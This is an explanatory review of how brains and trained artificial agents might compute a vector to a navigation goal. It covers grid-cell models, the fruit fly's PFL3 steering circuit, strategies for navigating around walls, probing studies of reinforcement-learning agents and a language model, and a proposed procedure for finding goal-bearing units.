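Small errors in phase can cause large errors in displacement. If the rat misreads the phase difference in the 30 cm module by a fifth of a repeat, or 6 cm, that module's list becomes −56, −26, 4, 34, 64 and so on. The best match within range is then around −30 cm, so the rat would set off in the wrong direction. The 20 cm module would not prevent this, because −30 fits it as well as 70 does. More cells in each module would help by making the phases more precise. Walls can also distort the grid pattern, and Bush and colleagues warn that such distortion would impair the calculation unless it affected all modules equally.

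On an open floor, the brain could do the same calculation along any two non-parallel axes and combine the results into a vector.

### Four possible networks

Bush and colleagues simulated four networks that could do this calculation, and all four computed accurate vectors. All four require the brain to retrieve the grid code for the goal while the animal is somewhere else.

One network uses rows of "distance cells", each of which stands for one position along an axis and receives input from the grid cells active there. One row represents the animal's position, and another represents the goal's. Both rows connect to a pair of readout neurons, and these connections grow stronger toward opposite ends of the axis. The relative firing rates of the two readout neurons therefore give the displacement between the animal and the goal. This design needs at least four distance cells for every location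 the brain can represent. Distance cells would be easy to recognise in recordings, because each would fire in a band across the floor.

Two other networks use fewer neurons because they don't compute absolute positions. They use "vector cells", each of which responds to one displacement. In the first network, the vector cell for the 70 cm in the example would receive input from pairs of grid cells that are 0.40 of a repeat apart in one module and 0.33 apart in the other. To respond only when both cells of a pair are active, its synapses would have to multiply their inputs, which is biologically doubtful. The second network avoids multiplication by using the theta rhythm. Grid cells for places farther ahead fire later in each theta cycle, so the timing of the goal's grid cells indicates the phase difference. But this network needs grid cells whose timing depends on progress along one fixed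 axis, and in 2015 it was unclear whether such cells exist.

The fourth network, called linear look-ahead, searches for the goal by shifting grid cell activity as if the animal were moving from its position along one axis at a constant speed. The search ends when the activity matches the code for the goal, and the search time gives the distance along that axis. The network reuses the connections that normally update grid cells during movement, but it takes longer for distant goals. Bush and colleagues note that people also take longer to respond when they imagine longer paths.

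Theta sweeps in rats resemble a look-ahead search, but that search has to run along arbitrary axes because the brain hasn't yet worked out where the goal is. The sweeps on the honeycomb maze already favoured the goal direction, so they seem to use the result of the calculation rather than produce it.

Vector cells would also differ from the goal-direction cells in bats, which change their firing as the bat turns. A vector cell for 70 cm east would fire whenever the goal was 70 cm east of the animal, whichever way the animal faced. Researchers could look for vector cells while a rat turns on the spot, as rats do on the honeycomb maze, because the cells' firing should stay the same.

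### How a fruit fly turns toward its goal

All four networks produce an allocentric vector, which the brain still has to convert into a left or right turn. The best evidence for how a brain could do this comes from flies that hold a straight course. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fixed fruit flies in place on top of a floating ball. When a fly turned on the ball, a bright bar moved around it as a distant landmark would. Flies in this setup often walk hundreds of body lengths at a constant angle to the bar, and different flies choose different angles.

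The fly's brain has a set of compass neurons called EPG cells, whose activity forms a bump that moves as the fly turns. Another set of neurons, the FC2 cells, has a similar bump. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the EPG bump moved by about as much, but on average the FC2 bump stayed where it was, and the fly then turned back to its old course. This is as expected if EPG cells signal the heading and FC2 cells signal the goal direction. Only 7% of trials met the strict criteria for this analysis, but a looser analysis of 59% of trials gave much the same result.

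The researchers also used light to activate FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the structure apart. If position in this structure stands for direction, the flies should have switched between nearly opposite courses. Their headings at the two places differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees the researchers predicted from where they aimed the light. The FC2 signal can therefore set the fly's course.

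EPG and FC2 cells both connect to 24 PFL3 cells, of which twelve promote left turns and twelve promote right turns. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues independently studied the same circuit in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (2024). In their model, both groups of PFL3 cells receive the same goal signal, but the heading signal is shifted 67.5 degrees in opposite directions for the two groups. The left-turn group's heading signal therefore matches the goal best when the fly faces 67.5 degrees to the right of the goal, and the right-turn group's when it faces 67.5 degrees to the left. The fly turns in the direction promoted by the more active group.

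### Why the cells must do more than add

The calculation needs one more ingredient, which is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let H be the fly's heading, G the goal direction and δ the size of the shift, with angles measured counterclockwise. Each group has N cells, and their preferred goal directions φ are evenly spaced around the circle. The two inputs to each cell add up to

left-turn cell: cos(H + δ − φ) + cos(G − φ)

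right-turn cell: cos(H − δ − φ) + cos(G − φ)

Suppose each cell's output is just this sum. Cosines at evenly spaced angles around a circle add to zero, so each group's total is zero whatever the heading and goal. A constant background firing rate would raise both totals equally, so the difference between them would still be zero and the fly would not know which way to turn.

Now suppose each cell squares its sum. For a left-turn cell, this gives

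cos²(H + δ − φ) + cos²(G − φ) + 2 cos(H + δ − φ) cos(G − φ)

Over the whole group, each of the two squared cosines adds up to N/2, regardless of H and G. Only the last term depends on how well the heading signal matches the goal, and it adds up to N cos(H + δ − G). The right-turn group works the same way with the opposite shift, so

left total = N [1 + cos(H − G + δ)]

right total = N [1 + cos(H − G − δ)]

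left total − right total = 2N sin δ sin(G − H)

G − H is the goal bearing, so the turning signal is proportional to its sine. The table shows the signal, in arbitrary units, for 12 cells in each group and a shift of 67.5 degrees. The 33-degree bearing comes from the first section's example, with the animal at (1, 1).

| Goal bearing | Left-turn group | Right-turn group | Signal to turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
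| 0° | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 33° left | 21.9 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| 90° left | 23.1 | 0.9 | 22.2 |
| 147° left | 14.2 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 180° | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |

Squaring works because two cosine waves add up to another cosine wave, which is taller when the two line up better. A taller wave has higher peaks but also deeper troughs, so its average doesn't change. Squaring makes the troughs positive too, so a taller wave gives a larger total.

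Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted PFL3 cells with a curve that stays near zero for weak inputs and then bends upward into a nearly straight line. Real neurons don't square their inputs, since a strongly negative input would then make them fire fast, but any curve that bends upward gives peaks more weight than troughs, so the turning signal still has the right sign. With this curve, the model explained 95% of the variation in the cells' average firing rates, but only about 30% of the variation from moment to moment. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal changed the strength of heading tuning in the cells' spikes but not in their membrane voltage, which suggests that the bend arises when a cell converts voltage into spikes.

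*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which is based on a wiring diagram of the fly's brain, puts the shift at about 90 degrees, while the fit to the recorded firing rates gave 48 degrees. The difference hardly matters because the shift affects only the factor sin δ in the formula. A shift of 48 degrees would make the turning signal 26% weaker than a shift of 90 degrees would, but the signal would still vanish when the fly faces the goal.

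### When the goal is behind the fly

The signal also vanishes when the fly faces directly away from its goal. The fly can't hold that heading for long, because the slightest turn to either side produces a signal to keep turning that way. That signal is weak at first, so the fly should turn around slowly, but Westeinde and colleagues found that flies facing away from the goal turn fast.

They attribute this to a third group, the PFL2 cells, whose heading signal is shifted by 180 degrees. The same calculation gives this group a total of N [1 − cos(G − H)], which is zero when the fly faces the goal and highest when the goal is behind it. PFL2 cells connect to both sides of the brain, so they can't set the direction of a turn, but in the model they amplify any difference between left and right. When the researchers activated them, the flies slowed down or stepped backward and turned, often in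 an unpredictable direction. This allows fast turns when the error is large and gentle ones near the goal, where a strong signal would make the fly overshoot.

### How strong is the evidence?

Several experiments support the steering model. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated PFL3 cells on one side, the flies usually turned toward that side. Activating a similar type of cell, PFL1, had no such effect. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* shows that DNa02, a neuron that helps steer the fly, receives direct input from PFL3 cells, along with signals about smell and temperature that could compete with the goal.

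To test whether flies need PFL3 cells to steer, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds. Flies normally face into the wind, and many returned to that direction after the wind stopped, even though the experimenters had moved the bar by 180 degrees. Of the six wind directions tested, flies with blocked PFL3 cells returned to about one fewer than control flies did. The effect was small, but the method reached only around 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells, and simulations that silenced a similar number predicted a loss of this size. The method also affected some other types of neuron, so the stimulation experiments are better evidence that PFL3 cells themselves steer the fly.

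The fly circuit only converts a goal direction into a turn, and it has no signal for distance. For an animal heading to a particular place, something like the grid-cell networks would have to supply the goal direction and keep it up to date.

No such circuit has been traced in mammals. Mussells Pires and colleagues point out that the total activity of either PFL3 group is tuned to the goal bearing, much like a single goal-direction cell in a bat, and suggest that mammals may use a similar calculation. Shelter-direction cells in mice carry the kind of signal such a circuit would produce, but researchers have not shown which neurons compute it. One could look for mammalian neurons that, like individual PFL3 cells, keep their preferred heading when the goal moves but fire more or less strongly at that heading.

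### Why a wall makes the vector misleading

Suppose a rat stands 50 cm south of a long wall, and its goal is directly opposite, 50 cm north of the wall. The only gap in the wall is 1.2 m to the east. The goal vector is 1 m due north, but the shortest route is 2.6 m long and starts 67 degrees east of north. A rat that follows the vector will walk up to the wall and get stuck. If it then drifts 20 cm east along the wall, the vector will point 22 degrees west of north, and following it will take the rat back west.

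Some goal-direction cells in bats seem to ignore barriers in this way, since they were tuned to the straight-line direction to the goal behind the curtain. The bats still reached the goal, so their brains must have accounted for the curtain in some other way.

One remedy is to point the vector at a subgoal, such as the gap in the wall, until the agent gets there, and then at the goal. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a model that does this. As in the networks above, one set of grid cells encodes the agent's position and another encodes its destination, which can be a subgoal. If the brain works this way, neurons tuned to the bearing of the current target should switch abruptly from the gap's bearing to the goal's when the animal reaches the gap.

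Path distance is another option because it takes the wall into account. A rat that always moves to shorten the remaining path will go to the gap. In the example, a spot just south of the wall is 50 cm from the goal in a straight line but 2.5 m away through the gap. A neuron tuned to a path distance of 50 cm should fire close to the wall on the north side but not on the south side, while one tuned to the same straight-line distance should fire on both sides. Most goal-distance cells in bats followed path distance, but the experimenters measured this in a room with no barrier.

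### Sweeps and learned directions

Forward sweeps could also find a way around the wall if they don't go straight through it. Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation*, argue that searching along straight lines works well in small open spaces but not in large or complex ones with obstacles. They point out that an animal never passes directly between places on opposite sides of a barrier, so the place cells for those places don't fire one after the other and the connections between them stay weak. A sweep that follows strong connections should stop at the wall or bend toward the gap. The attractor model of goal-directed sweeps has no wall in its sheet of place cells, so its sweeps would go straight through. The rats on straight tracks had sweeps into space they had never visited, which suggests at least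 some real sweeps don't depend on learned connections.

Dukenbaev and colleagues use a learned map of value. When their simulated robot reaches the goal, its place cells replay the route in reverse and strengthen their connections to a "reward cell", with smaller changes for places farther back. The reward cell's activity then rises along the route toward the goal, and the robot chooses the heading with the highest predicted reward. The model has place fields of several sizes, with the largest guiding the robot from far away and the smallest helping it manoeuvre around obstacles. The robot found shorter paths and learned faster with this combination than with fields of only one size. A neuron that worked like the reward cell should fire at very different rates at neighbouring places on opposite sides of a wall.

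Convergence sinks suggest a similar solution, in which each place cell learns a direction instead of a value. In a simulation of this idea, each place cell has a strength for each of eight directions of travel. At every step, the agent is most likely to move in the direction that is strongest across the nearby cells. Reaching the goal strengthens the directions that led there, while bumping into a wall weakens the direction just taken. In simulated mazes, the cells' preferred directions came to curve around obstacles. This happened even when the preferences were random at first, although the cells learned faster if they started with a bias toward the goal. The model predicts that place cells near a wall should have sinks closer to the gap in the wall than to the goal. But the learned directions lead to only one goal, so the agent has to learn new ones whenever the goal moves.

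### Predictive maps

The successor representation, an idea from reinforcement learning, avoids some of this relearning by separating the map of likely routes from the location of the reward. For each pair of places, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit place s′ after starting at place s, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = expected sum over future steps t of γᵗ × (1 if the animal is at s′ at step t, otherwise 0)

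The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of being at s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose the route around the wall consists of five places, A to E. The goal is at E, A is directly across the wall from it, and each trip ends at the goal. If γ is 0.8 and the animal always follows the route, M(s, E) is 1 at the goal, 0.8 at D, 0.64 at C, 0.51 at B and 0.41 at A. Without the wall, A would be one step from E and have a value of 0.8. An animal that moves toward higher values will go around the wall without computing a direction to the goal.

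If the reward moves, the animal only has to change R, and it can immediately use the stored M to compute new values for every place. A new wall is harder to adjust to, because M still contains the old routes until the animal has learned that they are blocked. M also depends on habit. If the animal has always walked from E to A and ended its trips there, M(A, E) is zero, and the map doesn't help it get back to E. The map also can't provide a shortcut across ground that the animal has never visited.

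Some theorists have proposed that place cells encode M, so that a place cell fires at s in proportion to how often the animal can expect to reach the cell's preferred place from there. The cell's field should then stretch backward along the usual route and end at the wall, with little firing on the other side unless a short path connects the two sides.

### What to look for near a wall

The table shows what each scheme predicts when a rat is across the wall from a familiar goal and knows where the gap is.

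| Scheme | Expected firing near the wall |
|---|---|
| Plain goal vector | Cells tuned to the goal bearing respond as if the wall were not there |
| Vector with subgoals | Cells tuned to the target's bearing follow the gap, then switch to the goal |
| Path distance | Distance cells fire differently on the two sides of the wall |
| Sweeps along learned connections | Sweeps stop at the wall or bend toward the gap |
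| Learned value map | Firing that signals value differs sharply between the two sides |
| Learned directions | Place cells near the wall have sinks closer to the gap than to the goal |
| Successor representation | Place fields end at the wall and stretch back along the usual route |

A brain could combine several of these schemes, for example by using a vector in open ground and a learned map near obstacles. Experimenters could test them in the honeycomb maze by keeping a row of platforms lowered as a barrier and measuring how quickly the neural code changes. A plain vector should not change when the barrier appears, and a subgoal could change as soon as the rat discovers the gap. Learned directions and the successor representation should change only gradually, as the rat experiences the new routes. If the experimenters then moved the goal without removing the barrier, the learned directions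 would have to change again, but much of the successor representation would remain useful.

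## What have trained navigation agents been found to represent?

A trained navigation network is easier to examine than a brain because researchers can read and change the activity of every unit. A network that reaches hidden goals may contain one of the schemes that theorists have proposed for animals. But many artificial agents receive the goal's location as an input at every step, whereas a rat has to remember where the food was. When the location is an input, it is unsurprising that a decoder, usually called a probe in this field, can find the goal inside the network. For each agent, one therefore needs to know how it gets the goal's location, in which reference frame the network represents it, and whether changing that representation changes where the agent goes.

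### Goals the agent has to remember

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to sleep, avoid predators, and find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, in a new layout each time. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Its only memory is the activity of 512 recurrent units, whose state at each step depends partly on their state at the step before.

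After exploring for a while, the agents returned to food patches they had already found, often by direct routes. A statistical model of their choices 50 steps before each meal showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and avoided patches where they had met predators. These preferences are behavioural evidence of goals, but the researchers decoded only positions from the network itself.

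The decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They did no better than chance with egocentric coordinates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoding of future positions as evidence of planning, which is consistent with the agents eating about once every 95 steps. However, a future position need not be a goal, as with the bat neurons that matched the bat's position a second later. To show that the agent represents a goal, a decoder would have to distinguish the patch the agent is about to visit from the other patches the agent knows.

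The position code also depended on an extra training task, in which the network had to report its own position relative to the start. When the researchers trained agents without this task, the linear decoders no longer beat chance. These agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so they could forage in a small arena without a position code that the decoders could read.

A goal that never moves doesn't have to appear in a network's activity. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained an agent to find an invisible reward in a virtual maze from first-person images. The reward stayed in the same place, but the agent started from a different place each time. In the part of the network modelled on the hippocampus, each of 16 visual features triggers activity that moves along a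 chain of 71 units, one unit per step. Seeing a landmark therefore affects the network's activity for about 70 steps.

Units in this network developed place fields, which shifted after the researchers moved the reward and trained the agent further. This resembles the remapping of place cells in mice. But the agent needed about 50 million frames, or roughly 6 million decisions, to learn the new location, while most of the rats on the honeycomb maze learned a new goal in a day. Such slow learning suggests that the network stored the goal's location in its connections, as a habit of moving a certain way from each place. The models in which each place cell learns a direction have the same limitation.

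Lin and colleagues tested whether the agent uses its spatial code by scrambling the output weights of the 32 units that carried the most spatial information in one layer. The success rate fell by only 4.9%, but the average trip grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794. Scrambling the 32 least informative units had no such effect. So the agent uses information about place, but this experiment doesn't show whether it also represents the goal.

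### Recalling the right memory

*Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (Zheng, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can switch goals from one trial to the next. The agent searches a 4-by-4 grid for a hidden target and receives a pattern of numbers that identifies the maze. At the end of each trial, it stores the state of its recurrent network with a key, a label computed from what it observes. Later it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and retrieves a mixture of the stored states, weighted toward those whose keys best match the query. A module that stands for the prefrontal cortex learns to compute the keys and queries.

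The most demanding version had two hidden targets, and an extra input indicated which one would give a reward. When the agent explored for one goal at a time, the keys and queries for each goal became similar to one another and different from those for the other goal. When the two goals alternated, the agent learned to match keys and queries for only one of them.

The keys and queries therefore represent which goal is relevant, while the agent has to get the goal's location from the retrieved memory. The CA1 signal for the arrangement of wells on the straight track was similar. In a version of the task with one target, agents that retrieved memories at random took longer to reach it. This shows that retrieving the right memory helps, but it does not show what would happen if someone changed the represented goal during a trial.

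The agent in Fang and Rajan (2025), *From Memories to Maps*, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its connections don't change during the test. It receives a record of an exploratory walk through a 5 by 5 grid, in which a list of ten random numbers stands for each square. From this record, it has to infer the best move from a given square. It performed almost perfectly if the record contained a single encounter with the reward.

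Even when the recorded walk reached the reward by a long detour, the agent took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through squares it had never seen. A chance policy took one in 2%. An agent that only repeated its earlier route couldn't take shortcuts. However, all the training grids had the same shape, so the network could learn the geometry beforehand and only had to work out where each square belonged. Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent stores intermediate results in memory and looks them up when it has to decide. The shortcuts alone don't show whether those results include a goal vector.

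### A ring of directions

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) reports a result that looks more like a goal vector. Jin and Jia trained a recurrent agent on random mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where it could see only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, they returned it to the start without resetting its memory, so it could take a better route on the next attempt. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

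When the researchers plotted the network's hidden states in two or three dimensions, the points often formed a ring. Nearby points on the ring corresponded to similar directions, and the inner and outer bands sometimes corresponded to different distances from the goal. But the researchers had sampled these states while the agent was repeating a nearly optimal route, so the ring could represent the direction of travel instead of the direction to the goal. The same problem arises with rats that run straight to the food. The main quantitative analysis compared the hidden states with images of whole paths, which also doesn't separate the direction of travel from the direction to the goal.

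Jin and Jia also intervened on the hidden states, but their paper gives two different accounts of the result. In the introduction, they report that perturbing the dimensions most closely related to the paths doubled path length and halved success. In the detailed results, the agent needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, whether or not those dimensions were randomized. Giving it the hidden state from the best route reduced this to about 50. That hidden state presumably contains the maze's layout and the route as well as the goal, so the improvement can't be attributed to a goal representation.

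### A language model with the goal in view

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid, with one letter marking the agent and another the goal. The map showed the whole grid, so the model did not need to remember anything. The agent moved up, down, left or right and had no heading, so the goal's direction could be defined only relative to the map.

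The researchers trained probes on the network's activity to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or open. On 11 by 11 grids, a nonlinear probe classified about 76% of squares correctly and a linear one 39%. The nonlinear probe often labelled squares around the goal as the goal, but its best single estimate of the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. Other probes estimated the length of the shortest path to the goal with an average error of about three steps.

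The model writes out some reasoning before each move. After this reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy on the next move rose from about 42% to 66%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from representing the surroundings to selecting an action. They also found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded from its activity. Some of these errors may therefore come from an imprecise internal map, although some of the moves would fit the decoded map by chance, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead closer to the goal.

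To test whether the decoded information affects behaviour, the researchers made pairs of maps that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. They then copied activity from the run on one map into the run on the other (activation patching). Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did, but only at the symbols of the map, which amounts to giving the model the other map, or just before the answer, which comes close to giving it the other answer. The probes therefore show that the goal's location is present in the network, but not that the model uses it in the layers they read.

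Objects that resemble goals also influenced the model. In grids with a key that opened nothing, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key. The probes had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the network represents a useless key the way it represents a goal. In a comparable result, retrosplenial neurons in mice responded to both open and closed shelters.

### Goals supplied as an input

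An agent that receives its goal as an input may not need to represent the distance to it. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares several ways of describing the goal to an agent in a simulated maze. One was based on exact path distances. Another gave each goal square its own list of random numbers, which identified the square but contained no information about the maze's geometry. The agents scored 30.0 with the exact distances and 31.9 with the random numbers. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.9 to 8.8, so distance information may help a little, but the agents seem to use little more than the goal's identity.

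*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) reports one of the few attempts to decode the goal bearing itself, using an agent that travels through real cities. Decoders used the activity of 256 recurrent units to estimate the allocentric positions of the agent and the goal, and the egocentric direction to the goal. The estimated direction was wrong by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A decoder that identified only which half of the circle the goal was in, and was right five times out of six, would have the same average error.

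Even this may overstate how much information about goal direction the network contains. If the agent was usually heading roughly toward its goal, a decoder that always output "straight ahead" would have an error below 90 degrees without using any of the network's activity. Comparing the decoder's error with that of the best constant guess would be fairer.

Other agents are given a picture of the goal. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2019) reports that what one such agent stored about its surroundings depended heavily on its current goal. This doesn't show that the agent represented the direction or distance to that goal.

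Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents that could sense their own movement and were given the goal's position relative to the start. Decoders could reconstruct a map of the surroundings from the agents' memory, and a second agent that started with the first agent's memory took shorter routes. These results concern the layout of the space, since the agents didn't have to work out where the goal was.

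### Changing the goal inside the network

The clearest example of a goal representation that controls behaviour comes from *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino and colleagues, 2018). According to the review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), the researchers trained a recurrent network in a square arena 2.2 m wide. The network learned to track its position from its own movements, and some units developed grid-like firing. When the agent found a hidden goal, the system stored the activity of the grid-like layer at that spot and gave it to the agent as an input on later trips.

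Silencing this stored goal code made the agent much worse at returning to the goal. When the researchers replaced it with the code for another place, the agent went there and searched. Nobody has yet managed this test with goal-tuned cells in the hippocampus. The result also supports the idea that a network can navigate by comparing the grid code for its position with the one for its goal. But the researchers had built the goal memory and its connection to the rest of the network, so the agent only had to learn to use it.

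In 2023, researchers analysed a maze-solving network that had developed a code for its goal, a piece of cheese, during training. Its input showed the whole maze, including the cheese. Several channels in one layer were active at the cheese's location, and increasing their activity at another location sometimes made the network go there instead. These channels encode the position of a visible object, not its direction from the agent.

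### Do grid-like units emerge by themselves?

Banino and colleagues' agent attracted attention partly because nobody had designed its grid-like units by hand. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) had reported that networks trained to track position from velocity developed grid-like units, along with units that fired along borders or in bands. The grid-like and border units appeared in an order consistent with studies of developing animals. Cueva and Wei suggested that such cells may be a natural way for a recurrent network to represent space efficiently.

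In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained a large number of networks and found that most learned to track position without developing grid-like units. The units appeared mainly with particular training targets, such as simulated place cells with a ring of inhibition around each field. The choice of targets also determined the spacing of the grids. This suggests that researchers who had earlier reported grid-like units had partly built the result into the training.

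Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that the negative results came largely from settings where it predicted none. The dispute is therefore less about whether design choices matter than about whether the choices that produce grids are independently justified. In either case, a network that tracks its position well is not by itself good evidence that brains need grid cells for the task.

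The dispute doesn't undermine the finding that Banino and colleagues' agent followed its goal code. But it limits what we can learn about animals from the agent, because the grid-like units and the way the goal entered the network both depended on design choices. The position code in ForageWorld also depended on a design choice, since it disappeared when the researchers removed the task of reporting position.

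### Which results resemble goal-direction cells?

The table compares what these agents contain with the nearest findings in animals.

| Agent | Source of the goal | What the network contains | Nearest finding in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | The agent's own choice among remembered patches | Past and future positions relative to the start | Bat neurons that match a later position |
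| Lin and colleagues | Training with a fixed reward | Place fields that shift with the reward | Remapping of place cells |
| Zheng and colleagues | An input naming the goal, plus memory | The goal's identity | CA1 signal for the arrangement of wells |
| Jin and Jia | Memory of earlier attempts | A ring of directions, with some sign of distance | Goal tuning or heading tuning |
| Arghal and colleagues | A visible map | The goal's approximate square and path distance | Goal-distance cells, for the distance |
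| *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* | An input | A weak signal of goal bearing | Goal-direction cells |
| Banino and colleagues | A stored code, supplied as an input | The grid code for the goal | None; similar to the proposed grid-cell networks |

In the city agent, researchers used a decoder to look for the same variable that bats' goal-direction cells represent. But a decoder that combines 256 units can succeed even if no single unit has a clear peak at one bearing. To claim that an agent has goal-direction cells, researchers would have to measure the tuning of individual units and rule out tuning to place and heading, as Sarel and colleagues did in bats.

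Several of the other agents were unlikely to develop such cells. The agents of Zheng and colleagues, Jin and Jia, and Arghal and colleagues move up, down, left or right on a fixed grid and never have to turn, so they can choose a move from the allocentric direction to the goal alone, without subtracting their heading. Even if their networks contain no units tuned to goal bearing, an agent that has to turn toward its goal might still develop them.

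## How could one look for a goal vector inside a trained agent?

Researchers can record every unit of a trained agent, put the agent in any situation, and rerun the same moment with one thing changed, none of which is possible with a rat. The procedure below adapts the animal experiments to use these advantages. Researchers have tried most of its steps on agents separately, but none of the agent studies described here combines them, so the procedure as a whole and the predictions in the table are inferences from the animal work.

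### What each kind of unit should do

The table shows how a unit's activity should respond when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| What the unit codes | Turn the agent on the spot | Move the agent without turning it | Move the goal | Block the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No change | Changes | No change | No change |
| Goal identity | No change | No change | No change, unless the agent switches to another goal | No change |
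| Allocentric goal vector | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Goal bearing | Changes | Changes, unless the agent moves along the line to the goal | Changes, unless the goal moves along that line | No change |
| Next action | Changes if the actions are turns and forward steps, usually not if they are compass moves | Changes only where a different action is best | Changes only where a different action is best | Changes if the agent has to detour |

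A goal-identity unit might be active whenever the agent is looking for water rather than food, wherever the water is. Other units may encode the goal's location in the room. Their activity would change when the goal moves, as a goal vector would, but not when the agent moves.

Goal bearing and next action are the hardest to separate, because an agent usually turns toward its goal. One way to separate them is to block the direct path with a wall the agent knows about. The activity of a bearing unit should still track the direction to the goal, while that of an action unit should track the detour. If the agent aims for the gap first, as in the subgoal models, the two vector rows would change as well. Another test, which needs no wall, is to compare a state where the goal is 40 degrees to the left with one where it is 100 degrees to the left. The agent may turn left in both, but a bearing unit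 should respond differently.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, come closest to filling in such a table. Their agent saw a simulated square room through a 240-degree field of view. In one task, the goal was unmarked and never moved. In the other, a red cylinder marked the goal, which moved every ten trials. After training, they placed the agent at each point of a 25 by 25 grid, facing each of six directions in turn, and mapped the activity of the 50 units just before the output. For the second task, they also put the agent in the centre and moved the cylinder over the grid.

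Units resembling place cells appeared in the task with the fixed goal, and units tuned to the cylinder's egocentric direction and distance appeared in the other task. But a unit that responds to red on the left side of the image would also be classified as an egocentric vector unit, so this result doesn't show that the agent represents a goal it can't see. Showing that would require a third task, in which the agent has to remember the location of an unmarked goal that moves between episodes.

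### The procedure

1. Record the network in states where heading, movement and goal direction vary independently.
2. Fit each unit's tuning to the bearing of a point in the room, and let the fit choose the point.
3. Compare nested models to see whether the goal improves the prediction of the unit's activity.
4. Decode the goal vector from the whole population at every time step.
5. Test the fitted models and decoders on goals that played no part in the fitting.
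6. Change the representation and see whether the agent changes course.

### Choosing the states

If the network has no memory, the experimenter can easily present every combination of position, heading and goal once. With 50 positions, 12 headings and 20 goals, that makes 12,000 combinations. This prevents a place cell from being mistaken for a goal cell merely because the agent usually faces the goal when it crosses the cell's field. The experimenter has to vary movement separately, for example by pushing the agent sideways or backward.

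A recurrent agent's activity depends on what happened before, so researchers can't test it by simply placing it in a chosen state. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the test data must be coherent trajectories that the agent could experience, and that researchers must choose policies that generate trajectories covering the possible situations. One option is to let the agent find the goal, then override its actions to steer it along varied routes. The honeycomb maze similarly makes rats take varied routes, because often neither of the two platforms they can choose between lies in the goal's direction.

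Taking over an agent's controls may disturb its memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines this problem in a simulated aircraft, using linear probes to read several variables from the recurrent state, including the geometry of the destination. The researchers trained the probes on 250 uninterrupted runs and tested them on 250 others. If a probe does worse after an interruption, the network may have lost the information, or it may only hold it in a form the old probe doesn't fit. To help distinguish these cases, the researchers also trained separate probes on the interrupted runs. A search for a goal vector needs the same control if it forces the agent along set routes.

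Even without interruptions, a probe can mislead if researchers test it only on routes the agent chose. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a system whose state they could not see, and probed their networks for that state. He notes that the result of a probe tested on an agent's own behaviour depends on both how well the network tracks the state and how few states the agent visits, so he also probed the networks during random play.

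### Fitting single units

The search for convergence sinks carries over to agents with one change. Units in many networks can have negative activity, and the mean resultant length then makes no sense, because it divides by the summed firing rates. A regression avoids this:

activity = α + β cos b + γ sin b

Here b is the bearing of a candidate point. Researchers would fit α, β and γ for each candidate, keep the point that fits best, and measure the fit on data they had set aside. They would then move the goal and repeat the search. If the unit codes goal bearing, the best-fitting point should move with the goal rather than stay at the centre of the room or at a wall.

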